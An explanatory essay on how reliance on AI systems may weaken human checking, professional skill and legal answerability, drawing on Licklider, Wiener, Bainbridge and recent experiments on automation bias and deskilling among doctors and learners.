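# Human dependence on AI systems and the preservation of legal responsibility and social control

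## What is human-machine symbiosis, and why might it make people less answerable?

Human-machine symbiosis is a working partnership in which a person and a machine depend on each other and their contributions are hard to separate. The idea dates from 1960, when few people had used a computer, but something close to it is now common at work. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes hospitals that use algorithms to find brain haemorrhages, governments that use them to distribute benefits, and militaries that use them to assess threats and recommend targets. In many such settings, a person still makes the final decision, at least formally.

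An old worry about these partnerships is that, as people come to depend on machines for their decisions, it may become harder to hold any person or organisation answerable for the results. Society may also find it harder to keep social control over the machines, meaning the ability to set rules for conduct, enforce them, and change or stop harmful practices. The worry rests on a series of linked claims about psychology, business and law. Many of the ideas behind it had appeared by mid-1960, in two papers published two months apart.

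### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had turned to computing, took the word "symbiosis" from biology and illustrated it with the fig tree. One species of wasp pollinates the tree, and the wasp's larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovary. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp cannot eat without the tree. Licklider hoped people and computers would come to depend on each other as closely, though he said no such partnership existed yet.

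Licklider began his case for symbiosis with his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked how he spent the hours he regarded as technical thinking, and found that about 85 per cent of them went on getting into a position to think. He looked things up, plotted graphs and converted other people's measurements to a common scale. Once, it took several hours of calculation to make six experiments comparable, and then only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested that a machine could take over most of the hours while the person still did most of the thinking.

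Licklider therefore planned for people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. Computers would do the routine work in between: retrieving information, running models, testing them against data and drawing graphs. Computers would also attempt some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but Licklider gave them "a clearly secondary status" there.

Licklider set this partnership apart from two other arrangements. In the older one, the machine is a tool that extends the human arm or eye, and the operator supplies all the initiative. The other arises when engineers try to automate a whole process, fail at some parts of it, and leave people to do those parts. These people, he wrote, "are there more to help than to be helped." He called such systems semi-automatic and did not consider them symbiosis. The difference is hard to see in an office, because the same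 operator at the same screen could be working in a symbiotic or a semi-automatic system, and an organisation could slide from one into the other without anyone deciding that it should.

Licklider expected that in many operations the human and mechanical contributions would "blend together so completely" that no analysis could neatly separate them. His example is a decision for which the person and the computer both find relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests a course of action that matches the person's intuition. Licklider was not writing about blame, but if such a decision goes wrong, it is hard to say whose it was, and even the person may not know.

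Licklider also wrote that people would handle very-low-probability situations, which was already one of the operator's most important functions in the systems of his day. Each such situation is unlikely, he noted, but together they are too common to ignore. In an invented example, if a thousand different mishaps each have a one in ten thousand chance of happening on a given day, the chance of at least one that day is nearly 10 per cent. So the human partner will meet rare and difficult cases fairly regularly, while the machine handles the easy ones.

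### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that building a machine does not guarantee that people can always step in and change what it does. He granted that people can in principle come to understand any machine they make, but they may do so long after it has finished its task, so that human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant."

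Wiener's evidence came from checkers programs that adjusted their own strategy by studying past games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who wrote it. The programmer had chosen every factor the program could consider but still could not foresee its tactics. Wiener concluded that with this kind of programming, both the designer and the operator lose an effective understanding of many of the steps the machine takes to reach its conclusions.

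An off switch does not solve this, because the operator may not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand without feedback about the body's position. When a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Bottles pile up slowly, so the machinery's speed is only part of the problem. The owner could have stopped production at any time but lacked the information that would have shown the need to.

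Licklider had made people the evaluators in the partnership. Wiener, without mentioning him, gave a reason to doubt that people could always do the job.

### The doctor's signature

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that drafts a diagnosis from each patient's notes, blood tests and scans. A doctor reads the draft, changes it if she sees fit, and signs it. A patient comes in with chest pain and a cough. The draft diagnosis is pneumonia, the doctor signs it within a minute, and the patient goes home with antibiotics. Two days later the patient collapses from a blood clot in the lung that was faintly visible on the scan.

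The signature makes the diagnosis formally the doctor's, but whether she actually made it depends on what happened in that minute. She may have looked at the scan, thought of pneumonia herself and found that the draft agreed, which is Licklider's blended case. Or she may have read the draft, found it plausible and signed. That would be delegated judgement, meaning a decision that formally belongs to a person but that a machine makes in substance. The file shows the same signature in both cases. In both, the hospital has also reversed Licklider's plan, since the machine proposes the diagnosis and the person comes second.

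### What it means to answer for a decision

A person is answerable for a decision when others can require them to explain it and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes this as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify his or her conduct, and a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. For the doctor, the forum might be the patient, the hospital, a licensing board or a court.

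Liability is narrower, a legal duty to compensate or be punished for a harm. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, shows the difference with a damaged car. You come home to find your parked car smashed, and a neighbour tells you he drove into it. You do not yet know whether he is to blame, but you expect an explanation, and you could criticise him for walking off with a shrug. His explanation clears him if he swerved to avoid a child, but not if he wasn't paying attention. Duff uses "answerability" only for the duty to explain, and "liability" for the blame or conviction that follows when the explanation fails.

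On this account, the doctor must answer for the diagnosis whether or not she was careless, because in ordinary morality people must explain even the harms they cause by accident. But dependence on the machine can already weaken her answer. If she can truthfully say only that the system proposed pneumonia and she saw no reason to object, she has explained very little.

Whether she should also be blamed depends on two conditions, knowledge and control. Duff gives the example of a guest who knocks over a valuable vase. His body caused the breakage, but it would be unfair to blame him if a running child had shoved him into the vase, because he had no control over his fall. It would also be unfair to blame him if someone had just put the vase behind a door, where he could not have expected it.

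The law largely takes the same view, at least for serious crimes. Hart observed in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* that all advanced legal systems make liability to severe punishment depend on the person's state of mind, and excuse people who were, for example, unconscious or mistaken about what they were doing. Duff gives two reasons for such a rule. Punishment is a burden that the state imposes by force, so people should have a fair opportunity to avoid it. A conviction also condemns, and nobody deserves condemnation for what they could neither know about nor help. People who think that blame exists to improve future conduct have a third reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* traces this view to Moritz Schlick, who treated the question of who is responsible as a question about where a motive would take effect. On this view, punishing someone who could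 not have acted differently gives a motive to the wrong person.

Fault-based liability requires proof of intent or carelessness, but lawmakers make exceptions by imposing strict liability, which holds a person liable for a harm without that proof. Hart noted that strict liability in Anglo-American criminal law mostly covers petty offences, such as selling adulterated milk, for which the usual penalty is a fine.

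Ignorance is not always an excuse either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, a new employee at a fitness centre, who presses a button he thinks is a light switch and starts the treadmill Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John had ignored a warning sign above the button, or thrown away the manual unread, most philosophers would say that his ignorance was his own fault and does not fully excuse him. A doctor who had the scan on her screen and never opened it is much like John in those versions of the case. A doctor who did open it, but had forty more drafts to sign that hour and had not read a scan unaided for years, is closer to the guest whom the child pushed. Much of the argument about dependence concerns how the first kind of doctor becomes the second.

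### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers call the process that leads to a decision a "loop", and describe a person as in or on it. A human in the loop must approve each decision, while a human on the loop monitors a running system and can intervene. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) drew this distinction for weapons. A robot with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command, while a robot with a human on the loop selects targets and fires under the supervision of an operator who can override it. The doctor is in the loop, but she would be on it if the hospital sent diagnoses out automatically and asked her to monitor them and recall any that looked wrong.

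These labels describe a person's position but not what the person does there. Human Rights Watch itself classed some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because it judged the supervision too limited to count. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues for dropping the vocabulary and objects that it sets no threshold for the quality of human involvement. The doctor is in the loop whether she spends ten minutes or ten seconds on a draft. Which label applies also depends on which process the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping speed and distance. Yet DiNapoli remarks that the phrase "in the loop" provides some comfort that humans are accountable in the end.

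### The argument, step by step

1. **People check less.** A system that is usually right gives its reviewer little reason to look hard each time. A doctor who has found nothing wrong in two hundred drafts reads the next one faster. Psychologists call the tendency to follow automated advice, or to rely on its silence, without enough checking, automation bias.

2. **They lose the ability to check.** Doctors keep their skill at diagnosis by diagnosing. One who spends years approving drafts gets less practice, and a younger colleague may never learn to work without them. The rare cases that Licklider reserved for people then reach people who are badly prepared for them.

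3. **Organisations gain from nominal review.** Careful review uses up the time that the hospital bought the system to save. A signature is cheap, and it still allows the hospital to tell patients and courts that a doctor decided. The hospital therefore has a reason to keep the signature and not much reason to pay for the work that should stand behind it.

4. **Blame falls on the wrong person or on no one.** After the patient collapses, the doctor's name is on the file, though she may have had little of the knowledge or control that would make blame fair. If a court blames her anyway, the people who chose the system and set her workload escape. If the court excuses her, the developer can point to her approval and the hospital can point to the developer, and it may turn out that nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

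5. **Withdrawal becomes too costly to threaten.** By this time the hospital employs fewer doctors who can diagnose unaided, and it has fitted its staffing and its patient numbers to the speed of the machine. A regulator who threatens to ban the system is threatening to close wards. The hospital and the developer both know that, so they have little reason to fear the threat. The power to ban remains in the statute book, but the society has lost some of its social control.

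These problems can arise even if the system diagnoses better than the doctors do, as it may well. Its accuracy makes one problem worse, because a reviewer who almost never finds an error has even less reason to look for one. Some of the steps can also happen without the others. Lost skill could make the system too hard to withdraw even in a country whose courts always found the right person to blame. A doctor who had kept her skills could still be wrongly blamed if the hospital gave her no time to use them.

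## Do people check what an AI system tells them?

A hospital that asks a doctor to approve an AI system's diagnoses relies on her to notice the wrong ones. AHRQ, a US government health agency, notes that this arrangement assumes that reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true. Psychologists began testing this assumption on pilots in the 1990s, and researchers have recently tested it on doctors using language models. The results only partly support the concern. People reject much of the advice they get from machines, but they often reject correct advice.

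### Lessons from the cockpit

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trace the idea of automation bias to the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whose early work was on pilots. Researchers in this tradition distinguish commission errors, where people act on wrong automated advice, from omission errors, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The doctor who signed the pneumonia draft made both errors when she accepted a wrong diagnosis and missed a blood clot that the draft did not mention.

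In one cockpit study, researchers gave pilots a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and every pilot who got it did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only reduce the power to idle. They made a commission error and also misjudged how they would behave, which is a reason to be careful with surveys in which professionals describe how thoroughly they check.

In a realistic simulation in 2005, experienced air-traffic controllers made omission errors while using a device that warned them several minutes ahead when two aircraft were on course to come too close. When the device failed near the end, considerably fewer controllers spotted the conflict than when they had handled the traffic without it.

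Omission errors are the main danger for a human on the loop, and commission errors are the more obvious danger for a human in the loop. Nearly all the recent experiments with doctors gave participants a proposed answer, so they provide much more evidence about commission errors.

### Why people might check less

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people accept an AI system's suggestions without checking them. Checking a suggestion takes much more effort than accepting it. People may also treat the machine as an authority with better judgement than their own. Many people put in less effort when they share a task with a colleague, and they may do the same with a machine. Time pressure and a heavy workload should make the problem worse, because they leave people less attention for checking.

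Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the explanations from effort and authority on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the worker had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the mistakes. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. Some workers, chosen at random, only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the correct one.

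The extra typing made people object less often, so they let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a wide-ranging review of research on AI risks, cites this result as evidence of automation bias. But the workers who had to type also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68 per cent compared with 66. This difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. Accepting more errors could still be dangerous in a hospital, where missing a wrong diagnosis usually does more harm than questioning a correct one.

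The evidence on authority comes from a survey of attitudes to AI that 1,230 of the workers had filled in a week earlier. Workers with a low opinion of AI caught more errors than those who admired it and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This fits the idea that people defer to a machine they respect, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so people who distrust AI may differ in other ways that help them with such a task.

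Other results from the same experiment are harder to explain by laziness or complacency. Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a 75 pence bonus if their accuracy was in the top tenth. This made no difference, though the bonus may have been too small to matter. Showing workers three correct or three wrong figures at the start made no difference either. The type of mistake did matter. Workers caught 82 per cent of the figures with a misspelt or swapped digit, and about 77 per cent of those copied from the wrong row or year, but only 31 per cent of the mistakes that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. They were probably looking at the tables but could not see what was wrong, so more diligence would not have helped much.

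Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Laboratories need such estimates because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold.

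The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, even though it made substantial errors on about half of the images. But in 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a right judgement in 38. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would have missed that the advice overturned more right judgements than wrong ones.

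The experts gave up right judgements equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times each. But these errors were larger under time pressure, missing the true percentage by about 28 points on average instead of 19. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when time was short, though the more experienced ones gave it less. These numbers are small, and some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. An expert who repeats an estimate after two weeks may cross a threshold without any advice, and no group repeated the task unaided. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that a ten-second timer is a poor imitation of a long list of waiting cases.

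### How to measure good reliance

The 38 lost judgements are 7 per cent of the 560 estimates that the pathologists made with AI. That rate is hard to interpret, because in many of those cases the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgement. It is more useful to count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right.

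Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two measures that do this:

- **Errors corrected:** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Right answers kept:** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held on to the right answer.

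An ideal reviewer would score 100 per cent on both errors corrected and right answers kept. Someone who accepts everything the machine proposes scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse.

Chanda and colleagues gave 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and uses a language model to write an answer with citations. They read the cited passages, rated whether each one supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. Across 736 decisions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

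In 171 cases the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the doctors corrected 110 of these errors (64.3 per cent). In another 48 the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6 per cent) and switched to a wrong one in the other 17. CORA was right in the remaining six of the 23 reversals from right to wrong, so wrong advice cannot explain them.

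Chanda and colleagues conclude that the doctors did not defer to the AI indiscriminately, and the results support this. The doctors missed 61 right answers by rejecting good advice, compared with 17 by accepting bad advice.

More troublingly, when CORA was wrong, doctors often gave up their own right answer if they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's. They kept their answer in only 8 of 23 such cases (35 per cent), compared with 23 of 25 (92 per cent) when they thought none of the passages supported CORA's. Apparent support also made doctors more willing to accept good advice, raising the share of errors corrected from 34 to 77 per cent. Readers who rely on the citations will therefore do well as long as the citations are a good guide, but a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without establishing that the answer is correct.

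The drop from 92 to 35 per cent rests on only 48 decisions, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 17 to 53 per cent. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who was already losing confidence in her own answer may have been more inclined to find support for CORA's. Still, the doctors did check the evidence, and reading it seems to have reassured them when it should not have.

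The procedure also helped the doctors by making them commit to an answer before they saw the machine's and judge the sources one by one, which ordinary work may not do. The doctor with the pneumonia draft starts from the machine's answer, so she may never form a view of her own that she could defend. Chanda's figures probably come from better conditions for checking than hers.

### Planting the errors

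Researchers can also test whether people check advice by deliberately adding errors to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included practice in critically evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources if they wished. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

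Assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence on both sides and sensible next steps. The group with clean advice scored 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5 and 76.1 per cent. Half the cases in the flawed-advice group came with sound advice, so the loss on the other half was probably about twice the average gap. The doctors did not have to use ChatGPT, but about 70 per cent in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

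The trial suggests that a course in AI may not be enough to protect doctors, and researchers have already followed it with a trial of behavioural nudges. But the first trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show why doctors given flawed advice did worse than doctors given good advice. The errors may have led them away from diagnoses they would have reached alone, which would be automation bias, or they may have just lacked the help that the other group received.

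The same difficulty affects a widely cited experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. It also reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

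People may check more carefully when the task is part of their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no sign of it in four. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, and where experts on realistic tasks did show the bias, it was much weaker. Five of the nine studies that found bias used online workers on questions in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a stranger would commit another crime. Results from online workers may therefore not apply to hospitals. The mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial cannot be discounted for this reason, because their participants were doctors working on medical cases, although no real patient depended on their decisions.

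The error rate also sets these experiments apart from ordinary practice. Half of the cases in the flawed group of the Pakistani trial came with bad advice, as did four of the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a system that failed so often. Frequent errors give people a reason to stay alert, and earlier research on automation suggests that operators become less watchful after long experience with a reliable machine. The argument about dependence concerns reviewers who spend months approving drafts that are almost always right, and none of these experiments tested that situation.

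### When deference is the better policy

A person who follows a system that is usually right will sometimes make a mistake by doing so, but may still do better than someone who relies on her own judgement. Following wrong advice is treated above as a failure, but we don't usually call a junior doctor biased for deferring to a consultant. If the system is more accurate than its reviewer, the reviewer's objections will usually be wrong, and acting on them will harm patients.

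In the data from Chanda and colleagues, there were 219 cases where either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of them, or 78 per cent. We can use the same counts to calculate how the doctors would have done under other policies.

| Policy | Right answers out of 736 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore CORA | 521 | 70.8% |
| What the doctors actually did | 608 | 82.6% |
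| Accept every answer from CORA | 644 | 87.5% |
| Switch to CORA's answer only when it is right | 692 | 94.0% |

The doctors would have answered 36 more questions correctly if they had accepted everything the AI system told them, so by that measure they checked too much or too poorly.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. Doctors with access to a language model scored a median of 76 per cent and doctors with only conventional resources 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Access to the model helped the doctors little, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a later review, calls the results sobering for people who had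 put their hopes in collaboration between doctors and AI.

That trial used GPT-4, now an old model, but newer work has not overturned the pattern. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) describe a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. But the doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found no advantage for teams of doctors and AI over AI alone.

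The gap in ability may be growing. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case in steps, asking questions and ordering tests as a doctor would. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results, and Park (2026) gives the main figures on the Korean news site iNews24. On 304 very hard published cases, the system was right 83 per cent of the time. General physicians were right 36 per cent of the time with textbooks and internet searches, and 22 per cent without. On a set of cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47 per cent.

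The comparison somewhat favors the system because, as Park notes, hospitals normally send such hard cases to specialists or teams. It was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish what would happen to patients. Because the doctors worked without the system, the comparison cannot show how well a doctor would review its diagnoses. But it does support the objection's premise that, on cases like these, a generalist who overrules the system will usually be making a mistake.

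There is also plenty of evidence that people overrule machines too often, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. *Medical Economics* reports that it appears in about three-quarters of the studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with cadets at the West Point military academy on an identification task. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0 per cent of the time and the cadets 3.9 per cent, but the cadets were no more likely to accept correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

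The more accurate an AI system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to reduce the number of errors. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in every 1,000 drafts, and a doctor catches and corrects six of them. If she also wrongly overrules 2 per cent of the 990 correct drafts, she adds about 20 new mistakes and does more harm than good. To reduce the total, she would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about six in every 1,000 correct drafts. Asking for a second opinion on a doubtful draft does less damage than overruling it, but second opinions cost money.

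### What deference does to answerability

A system that is better than a doctor on average can still be worse on a particular case. In most of these experiments, the doctor and the system read the same written description, so the doctor had no extra information about the patient. On a ward, she might notice that a patient with chest pain has one swollen leg, or learn that he has just come off a long flight, and either would make her think of a clot. If the system never received these facts, its average accuracy is a poor reason to defer to it. But she will only find them if she examines the patient herself, which is unlikely when the hospital gives her a minute per draft.

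In the table, accepting only the right answers beats accepting every answer by 48 questions, a gap that a skilled reviewer could in principle close. She would have to tell good advice from bad, which is what people did worst in the experiments. Online workers caught swapped digits but missed conceptual mistakes. Doctors resisted wrong answers that seemed unsupported but mostly accepted them when a citation seemed to back them. If systems get better at avoiding obvious errors, a larger share of the remaining errors will be the kind that reviewers miss.

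The argument about dependence should therefore start from a narrower claim, that people don't reliably catch a machine's mistakes, particularly mistakes that look well supported or take expert knowledge to see. The experiments support this claim. People don't accept everything a machine tells them, and sometimes they would do better if they did. The claim also doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or irrational. A sensible doctor working with an AI system that diagnoses better than she does will defer to it more as it improves, and her patients may well be better off.

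A doctor who defers to an AI system because it has a better record has still delegated her judgement. That record may justify the hospital's decision to use the system, but it does not explain why a particular patient was sent home with antibiotics.

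## Do people who rely on AI lose the ability to check it?

The doctors in these experiments had learned to diagnose without AI, and they still missed many of its mistakes. Doctors who have spent years approving AI drafts may miss more, because they will have had less practice diagnosing on their own. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic version of this argument in 1983 about operators of automated plants. Researchers have only recently tested it on people who use modern AI, and the evidence is stronger for people learning a skill than for experts.

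### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers who thought operators unreliable tried to replace them with automation. The engineers left operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and expected them to watch the machine and take over if it went wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both watching the machine and taking over from it.

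Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-judged adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has only been monitoring the process may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. They learn it mainly by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were depending on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

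Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, even though they now have less. The machine handles ordinary conditions, so they step in when something unusual has gone wrong.

Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An alarm helps, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, Bainbridge wrote, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," since the operator has no good way to judge the computer's decisions.

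It follows that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

### Out of the loop

Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has been watching an automatic plant may lack that feel when an alarm sounds. In what researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem, people perform worse when automation fails, partly because their skills have faded and partly because they have lost track of what the system is doing. This can affect even people formally assigned to oversee the system.

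Training can restore a skill, but even an expert needs time to work out what an AI system has been doing. For example, a consultant who took over a patient that an AI system had managed for a week would have to find out which tests it had ordered and what it had ruled out before she could tell whether it had made a mistake.

### Do experts lose their skills?

Reliance on AI could weaken checking in three ways. Experts could lose the skill, novices could fail to learn it, and people who still have it could stop using it. The remedy depends on which of these happens. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that lost skill is in principle the simplest to fix of the training problems it covers, because the learner can go back to practising.

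*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77 per cent of US physicians said they were worried about losing skills. The best-known evidence that doctors do lose skills when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopy, where they look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of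 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The drop may be real but have a cause other than lost skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, especially when the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. They also found just as many advanced adenomas as before, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes as hard to reconcile with a loss of skill.

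The clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for this rise, and they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Hurried work could explain that, but so could a decline in the doctors' skill that the AI only partly made up for.

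A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured skill by counting the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

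| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped.

The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI also did not improve these doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited, but they were still learning, and ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

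*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) also found no decline. It followed a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI held steady, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that the team included developers of the system.

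These studies give little support to the idea that experts lose their skills within months. They are a weak test of Bainbridge's argument, though, because the operators she described had stopped doing the work, while a doctor using this kind of AI still steers the instrument and looks at the screen.

### Do novices learn less?

The evidence on novices is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign people to learn with or without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a programming library none of them had used. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had an AI assistant that could write all the code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

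The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, so experienced people can also miss out on learning when their work changes.

The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. If so, the programmers who used AI missed practice that would have taught them to spot its mistakes.

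How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four participants who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, almost as much as the group without AI, and took less than three minutes longer than the first four. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the seven may have been better programmers to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't measure what anyone would know a year later.

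A larger trial in schools supports the same conclusion. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes how Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did 48 per cent better in practice than students without access, but 17 per cent worse in the exam, which they took without AI.

But the loss isn't inevitable. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had trained with an AI code generator did about as well as those who had trained without one when both groups worked without it a week later. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that AI tutors can prevent the loss by holding back answers, though they have not yet made students better than those who learn without AI.

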